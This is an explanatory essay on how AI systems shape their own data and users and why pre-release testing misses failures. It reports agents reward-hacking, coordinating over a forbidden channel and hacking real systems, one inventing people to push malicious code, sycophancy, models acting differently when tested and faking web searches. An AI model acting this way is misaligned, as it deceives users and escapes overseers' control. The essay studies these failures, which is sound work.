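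Some agents ended their own runs early, risking failure on their task, so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. Cotra had not expected them to be so willing to help. A simple theory of reward hacking would predict that each agent pursues its own score and leaves the risks to others. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised collaboration came from its training for teamwork, in which agents do better by sharing information through an official tool. That training is useful, but it apparently also affected agents that were supposed to work alone.

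Reward hacking was already a familiar problem, and people had foreseen other parts of the incident in general terms. ExploitGym's creators had warned that a few of its tasks might be impossible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The hardest 22 per cent of tasks accounted for 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board. In February, Shapira and colleagues had warned that communication between agents could lead to coordination failures, citing a 2019 paper in which David Manheim predicted that agents might accidentally steer one another off course. METR has since collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

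On 27 June, OpenAI's staff already knew that agents were using a forbidden channel in a test of hacking ability. They knew enough to act, even though none of these warnings described 700 agents attacking a particular company.

### Absent safeguards and responsibility

OpenAI replies that its customers use models under very different conditions. It ran the tests without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewers built into its products, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. After the incident, OpenAI tested the product version of its coding software on ExploitGym and found that models compromised systems outside the task less than 1% as often as with the simpler research setup. It also gave the automatic reviewer records of runs involved in the incident, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

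This is a reasonable argument against assuming that ordinary users face the same risk. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it chose which safeguards to test after it knew what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research could not determine how well the safeguards work, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from the investigation. A hundredfold reduction might also have a larger effect in a group than in one agent, if it brings *R* below 1 and stops bad practices from spreading. OpenAI's figure measures how often models misbehave, not how strongly they would influence one another.

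Another question is why the strongest models were running with the weakest protection. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from how the company designed the tests and what its managers decided. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident. Nguyen and colleagues fear that inquiries that focus on the models' behaviour will give the company a defence.

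The dates support their concern. No agent made the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and no agent restarted it on 7 July. Studying the agents is still necessary, because a company that replaced its managers but trained its agents the same way could have the same trouble again.

### Agents that met in public

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The best-documented comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

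AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

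AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped from its test environment. It had accepted the risk of allowing this access with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI terminated all the runs within about an hour of an alert on 28 July. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

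Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but the rate varied widely between models. Nine of the ten were among AISI's 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI had put the agents in separate virtual machines, but they could all visit GitHub.

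## How systems change the data and people that shape them

Agents can influence later agents by leaving messages, as AISI's did on GitHub. A model can also influence later models without leaving messages, because its predictions and answers change what people do and write, and developers train the next version on the results. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's effects become inputs that change what it does next. Some loops settle down by themselves, while others keep growing. A system's own records can make a loop hard to detect.

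### Predictions that change what they predict

Merton saw that public predictions can alter the society they describe. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of this effect in trained models, and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank may charge a high interest rate, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. Traffic forecasts change the routes people take, and crime forecasts change where police go.

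To the developer, this looks like distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now meets. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data. In symbols, if θₜ is the current model, *D*(θₜ) is the data that arise while it is in use, and ℓ is the penalty for errors, then

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ on *D*(θₜ)

Retraining produces the model that would have done best on the data its predecessor helped to create. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single model if two conditions hold. The data must respond only weakly to changes in the model, and the penalty for errors must rise steeply enough as a model departs from the best one that a small change in the data cannot change the best model much.

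Suppose a video site predicts the weekly views of its cooking videos and promotes them in proportion to the prediction. Without promotion, the videos would get 10,000 views, and each predicted view adds *e* more. When the site retrains, it predicts the number of views it just observed, so the next prediction is 10,000 plus *e* times the last one.

| *e* | Predictions after a start at 0 | Long-run result |
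|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | Settles at 100 |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows without limit |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |

For squared error, the theorem's condition is that *e* lies between −1 and 1. The last row resembles what happens when a traffic app reports that a road is clear. Drivers fill the road, the app then reports that it is blocked, and drivers avoid it until it is empty again.

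When *e* is 0.5, the site ends up predicting 20 and observing 20. An accuracy check would show no error, although the system has doubled the quantity it predicts. Past errors wouldn't reveal this influence either, because they fall from 10 to 5 to 2.5, as they would if the model were learning about a fixed audience. To detect its own influence, the site would have to stop promoting some of the videos and see how many people still watched.

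Retraining can settle on a model that is not the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit an imaginary bank. If the bank predicted a 50 per cent risk of default for everyone, 70 per cent of one group of borrowers and 30 per cent of another would default. Moving a group's predicted risk by ten percentage points moves its true default rate by two points in the same direction. Retraining settles at predictions of 75 and 25 per cent, which match the true rates. Predictions of 83 and 17 per cent are exaggerated, since the true rates are then only 77 and 23 per cent. But their average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because they push the true rates further from 50 per cent, which makes it easier to predict who will default.

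*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) developed ways to search for this lower-error model directly, because retraining can settle on a model far from it. But it may be the wrong model for a bank to use, since it gains accuracy by pushing more of the riskier group into default.

People often make predictions in order to change the outcome. A doctor estimates a patient's risk of heart disease in order to reduce it, and a warning that leads to successful treatment will look like a false alarm. Even so, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes they influence, but that such predictions can be useless. Suppose each borrower's chance of repaying always becomes whatever the bank predicts. A prediction of 50 per cent for everyone would be perfectly calibrated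 but would reveal nothing about who will repay. A prediction of 100 per cent would also come true, and everyone would repay.

These results show what can happen, but they don't measure how strongly people respond to real models. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but simulated the applicants' reactions. Their theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas people may react differently the second time they encounter it.

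### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

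OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using a score that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes intended to improve the use of memory and add fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

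User ratings are a useful training signal, but giving them more weight can make a system more flattering. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have 20, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the split changes to 60 and 40, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training begins to strengthen flattery.

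Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of behaviour generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some experts who tested the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company decided that the users' positive reactions outweighed the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

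OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Complaints spread quickly. A user in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, wrote that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Willison (2025), who covers AI on his blog, called it a big story and said several journalists had contacted him about it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

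OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its written principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not check for it. The experts' unease was another warning, but it was vague and conflicted with all of the company's metrics.

The ratings were a poor guide partly because each one concerned a single answer. Someone can enjoy praise for one draft without wanting an assistant that praises every draft, and OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. How much the ratings contributed is still uncertain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once. Public complaints, a different kind of feedback, ended the episode in April 2025, before anyone could see what happens when a company keeps training on ratings of a flattering model. Users who like flattery might stay while others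 leave, which would make the next set of ratings favour flattery even more.

### Models that learn from models

Besides ratings, a model's output can reach its successors through the web, where developers collect much of their training text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million pages and corrected for the errors of AI-detection software. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, up from nearly none before 2022. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It was 27.5 per cent on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 per cent on the most prominent sites.

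*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what could happen if models learned mainly from the output of earlier models. Each generation would gradually lose information about the original data, a process the paper calls "model collapse". Rare content disappears first. For example, a word that makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 words. If it is absent and the next model learns only from that sample, neither that model nor its successors can recover the word. The remaining words can be lost in the same way in later generations, and in this idealised case the process continues until only one word is left.

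Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text written by the one before. Later generations increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some errors that it would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

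*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a reply by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), focuses on that last result. Developers don't normally delete their old data when they collect more. The researchers trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Errors rose with every round when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to it. The larger dataset does not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but wholly artificial datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

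The mathematical analysis uses a much simpler model, which fits a straight line to noisy data. If the first generation's squared error is 1, it grows to 100 after 100 generations when each generation's data replace the previous generation's. If the data accumulate instead, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so it adds at most 1/*n*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, however many generations follow.

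Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Errors still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites later work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, or that collapse still happens when real and artificial data are mixed.

Part of this dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because the error had stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a demanding standard, comparing each model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model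 can fail that test without becoming useless. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating a lot of artificial data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and his colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forecasts depend on unrealistic experiments, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) supports both conclusions. It confirms that fresh data stop the decline and that accumulation prevents collapse. In its experiment, OPT-125m lost its variety over ten generations when the researchers kept only the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, whereas keeping a random half did no harm. The choice of which artificial text to keep can therefore matter more than the amount. A model that has lost rare cases may still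 do well on average, and the people who need those cases, such as speakers of a minority dialect, would notice first.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out poor or offensive text might seem to make a model's output safe to train on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

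1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes chooses cats, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although no reader could find a reference to cats in its training data. One proposed explanation is that a model's words and numbers are entangled, so making it favour "cat" slightly changes which numbers it favours. A student with nearly the same weights could then match those numbers by shifting towards cats. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that Cloud's team did not see the effect when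 teacher and student came from different original models, which this explanation would account for.

Unlike model collapse, subliminal learning doesn't necessarily make a model perform worse, and the trait it passes on could be good or bad. Xie and Hu warn that a student model could inherit malicious traits this way. Companies often train models on the output of their own earlier models, and the old and new models may share the same starting weights.

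Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers removed them. These experiments used small open models, and the fragility may not extend to larger systems. Cloud's team saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

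Other work has found more ways for traits to pass between models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reported that animal preferences passed through all eight new kinds of training task it tested, again with LoRA, and offers a method to detect and block such transfers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a student can pick up a trait even when it trains only on its own answers, if the judge model that scores them has the trait. They detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but was a different model.

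A trait can also persist through more than one round of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on numbers the teacher generated. They trained each later copy on numbers from the one before, for ten generations. The teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. After the initial drop, the rate in each generation was on average about nine-tenths of the previous one. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues ran three chains and chose two of the teachers because most of their output would pass the filter on training data, so a typical teacher might transmit less.

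When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers on every question. Someone who tested only their answers under those conditions would have concluded that the trait was gone.

### Effects on the people who use models

People are part of these loops too. If their language or opinions move towards those of models, later training data will as well. The growth of AI text on the web doesn't show that people are changing in this way, because they can publish AI text without changing how they speak.

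Recordings of speech are better evidence of a model's influence on how people use language. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in transcripts of academic talks on YouTube after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests that people picked up the words from the model, directly or through other people. But some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, and more frequent use of a few words is a small change in a language.

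In a controlled experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants' texts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Because the researchers controlled which assistant people used, this is good evidence that a model can shift stated opinions. It is much weaker evidence of lasting change, since the survey came straight after one task on one subject.

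In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) suggests that AI systems may gradually change the values by which people judge them, for instance by making people more willing to let AI act on its own. He calls this "performative target shift" and argues for it without presenting measurements. If he is right, rising user satisfaction could mean that models have improved, that people have come to want what models provide, or both.

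The video site could distinguish its influence from its accuracy by leaving some videos unpromoted. The same comparison is harder for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because people who never use it still talk to its users and read what they write.

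## What testing before release can and cannot reveal

A company can find out how a chatbot changes its users only after people start using it. Before release, the company relies mostly on tests in which staff or automatic graders give the model a set of tasks and count the failures. Finding a failure proves that it can happen and gives developers a chance to fix it, but a test that finds no failures is much harder to interpret.

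### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the tasks it will be used for, and testers give it *n* of those tasks, picked at random. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this chance drops to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. If *n* trials produce no failures, the testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

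If a model completes 10,000 trials without failing, its true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day would fail 300,000 times a day. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but nobody can tell from these tests. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, testers would need three billion trials without a failure.

Testers would need even more trials if the trials were not independent. If they write 100 questions and ask each in 100 slightly different ways, the 10,000 answers may contain little more information than 100 would, and 100 trials without a failure only put the failure rate below 3 per cent.

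Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which the acceptable chance of failure may be one in a billion over ten hours. A system that just meets this standard runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

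Butler and Finelli examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the standard, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, run them together and take a majority vote. This works well if the versions fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Even a century of testing would probably miss a joint failure that happens once in ten million hours.

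AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run many copies of a model and test short tasks quickly. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can sometimes verify very low failure rates when a test takes much less time than real use. But someone must also judge whether each result is correct, which can take longer than the test. An agent may work on a task for hours, and a grader may need to check every file it changed.

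Most uses of AI do not need to meet the reliability standards set for aircraft. A few thousand trials can show that a model is reliable enough to draft routine letters, but not that it will almost never do something catastrophic. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

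### Extrapolating from small tests to large-scale use

A model that answers a dangerous question safely in one test might still answer it unsafely one time in 1,000, which a simple count of failures doesn't show. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for each test question and use the highest values to forecast the risk of unsafe answers when people ask many more questions.

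Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In the formula Jones and colleagues use, every further tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent by the same fraction.

| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one | Basis |
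|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. Jones and colleagues tested it on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using questions designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were that close. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The formula's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

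A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean one in 100 or one in 10,000. But a developer can learn much more from such a forecast than from a clean test record, which would look the same in either case.

The forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same source as those the model receives after release. Attackers break this assumption when they study a model and change their approach. Each forecast depends on only the ten riskiest test questions, so an unusual batch can distort it. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against at most 500,000 questions, whereas developers of popular models may need forecasts for billions. Developers also have to choose in advance which behaviour to forecast.

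### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Statisticians can also estimate the chance that the next incident will be of an entirely new kind, using a method called the Good–Turing estimate. If a company has recorded 500 incidents, and 40 kinds appear exactly once, that chance is about 40 in 500, or 8 per cent.

Any of the 500 incidents could have been the last to arrive. For 40 of them, none of the other 499 was of the same kind, so the company would have been seeing that kind for the first time. If the next incident comes about in the same way as the others, the chance that it will be new is also roughly 40 in 500, or 8%.

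Analysts cannot tell from the estimate what the new kind will be, how much harm it will do, or how many other kinds remain unseen. The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its records. If analysts put "deleted the wrong file" and "deleted the wrong email" into one category, they will have fewer kinds that appear only once, and the estimate will fall even though the system has not changed.

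The estimate also stops being reliable when the model or its uses change. Suppose the company gives its model a tool for making payments. Soon one incident in ten involves the tool, and half of those are of new kinds. If the rate for the other incidents is still 8 per cent, the overall chance that the next incident will be new rises to 12.2 per cent. Nobody could have calculated this from the 500 earlier incidents, because none of them involved a payment. A new use can have the same effect without any change to the model, for example if people who had used it to write code begin to ask it about their medicines.

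### Differences between tests and use

Payments and medical questions are examples of distribution shift, which here means that people use a system in situations that differ from those in which developers tested it. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem, because they will leave out the same important situations.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. They cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions, models that did well on medical tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.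 Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to make some models answer it after they had refused the original.

The format of a test can also affect the result. Multiple-choice questions, for example, can give a misleading picture of a model that will write open-ended answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and recommends testing models in every form developers plan to use.

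Measurements of ability have the same weakness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with the benchmark's standard software setup and 99.9 per cent with a specialised one. Someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do with better software. In a test for a dangerous ability, that mistake could lead a company to release a model with too few safeguards.

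### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. When a model can tell the difference, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well in use.

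In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or a real conversation. The model correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. It also mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

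These figures show what a model can do when asked, which is different from what it does unprompted. Statements that the model was being tested appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in alignment tests, but in about one case in 5,500 in real use.

Newer models show more of this awareness. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 put it into words significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two Astra models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground.

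These findings make the good results harder to interpret, but they don't show that the results are false, because a model that recognises a test will not necessarily change its behaviour. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider its findings on test awareness. At the model's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "as the models become more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder," according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

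### Rehearsing a release with real conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest building tests from real conversations with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a message from the user, and let the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counts instances of various kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are real, the new model has few clues that it is being tested. On three measures of test awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use.

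The researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after several GPT-5 models came out. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, covered only some of these cases. In those cases, the usual tests were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time.

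The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the results, although they had improved the method since the model's release. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. The simulation was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

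The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers can reduce. When the researchers removed those differences from the calculation, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour was a factor of about 2.5.

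The method's most encouraging success also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later found that an automatic search of simulated conversations would have revealed the behaviour before release, even though nobody had been looking for it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an untested agent act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge model shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as random guessing, after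 the researchers gave the imitating model resources such as a copy of the original code and records of past responses.

Even a perfect simulation would miss most very rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Old conversations also contain only what people asked an older model to do. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

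Companies have the best data for these simulations, and outsiders usually can't see it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Independent researchers could therefore make rough forecasts for chatbots without a company's records, though the study did not test whether this works for agents.

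### Learning from a staged release

The most direct way to learn about new uses is to let a limited number of people try a model first. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a small internal release before making it available to more of its staff. The company reports that this experience shaped the safeguards for the public version, including a system that monitors the model for misaligned behaviour. CNA reports that OpenAI then released the model to a limited set of customers, and more widely over the following days.

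Testing a new model on a small share of a large service's traffic can expose rare failures. If the model handles 1 per cent of a billion daily uses, a failure that occurs in 3 of every 10,000 uses will happen about 3,000 times on the first day, and a one-in-a-million failure about ten times. But somebody still has to recognise them as failures, and the users in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o liked the model.

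The first users of a model may also differ from later ones. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Such partners can find technical faults, but they probably won't use a model the way a lonely teenager or a fraudster would. Some harms also take longer to develop than a trial lasts. A trial of a few days cannot show whether people lose a skill after a year of leaving it to a model.

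Incidents at one company can change how others interpret their own tests. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". In 2026 it raised that rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Imagining harms and forecasting them

People can also look for possible harms before there is anything to test, and Bengio and colleagues list several structured ways to do so. In threat modelling, a team works out step by step how someone or something could cause harm. In scenario planning, the team develops plausible futures and asks how risks would arise in each. In system safety analysis, it looks for harm that could come from the connections between parts of a system, including its users.

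A team could have applied such an analysis to Muse, the Meta agent that sold Matt Robb's keyboard. The team would list the agent's important actions, such as accepting an offer or sharing an address, and ask what could happen if the agent took each one too early, with the wrong person or not at all. The results would probably include accepting an offer before the owner has seen it, and the team could then require confirmation. However, the right question is much easier to find after an accident, and a long list of possible harms is of little use if nobody can decide which ones deserve attention.

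Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail, lets testers adapt to what they find. But Bengio and colleagues note that the results depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Failing to find a problem does not show that the risk is low. They also conclude that there is still little evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world.

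Forecasts are easier to evaluate because researchers can compare them with what happened. Neither people nor AI systems have a strong record of predicting unfamiliar failures. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, and leading AI models did little better than chance in a forecasting test by Chen and colleagues.

Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish the rates of misbehaviour they expect before releasing a model, then measure the real rates in the same way afterwards. After several releases, outsiders would know how large a company's forecasting errors usually are, and could allow for them when reading its next forecast.

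## How speed outruns detection and correction

A developer who forecasts a failure accurately still has to catch it when it happens. People must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and stop it. Each step takes time, and the delay before anyone notices is the detection lag. If a system does harm at a steady rate, the total before it stops is

harm = rate × (noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping)

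Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each take ten actions a minute, and someone gives them all a faulty instruction. The company's staff need three hours to stop them.

| Delay | Minutes | Actions taken meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 120 | 120,000 |
| Understanding | 30 | 30,000 |
| Deciding | 20 | 20,000 |
| Stopping | 10 | 10,000 |

The agents take 180,000 actions in all. A stop button that worked in 35 seconds instead of ten minutes would prevent about 9,400 of them, or 5 per cent. Halving the time it takes to notice the problem would prevent 60,000, or a third. Most of the actions may be harmless, but even if only one in 1,000 does damage, each change would prevent the same proportion of the harmful ones.

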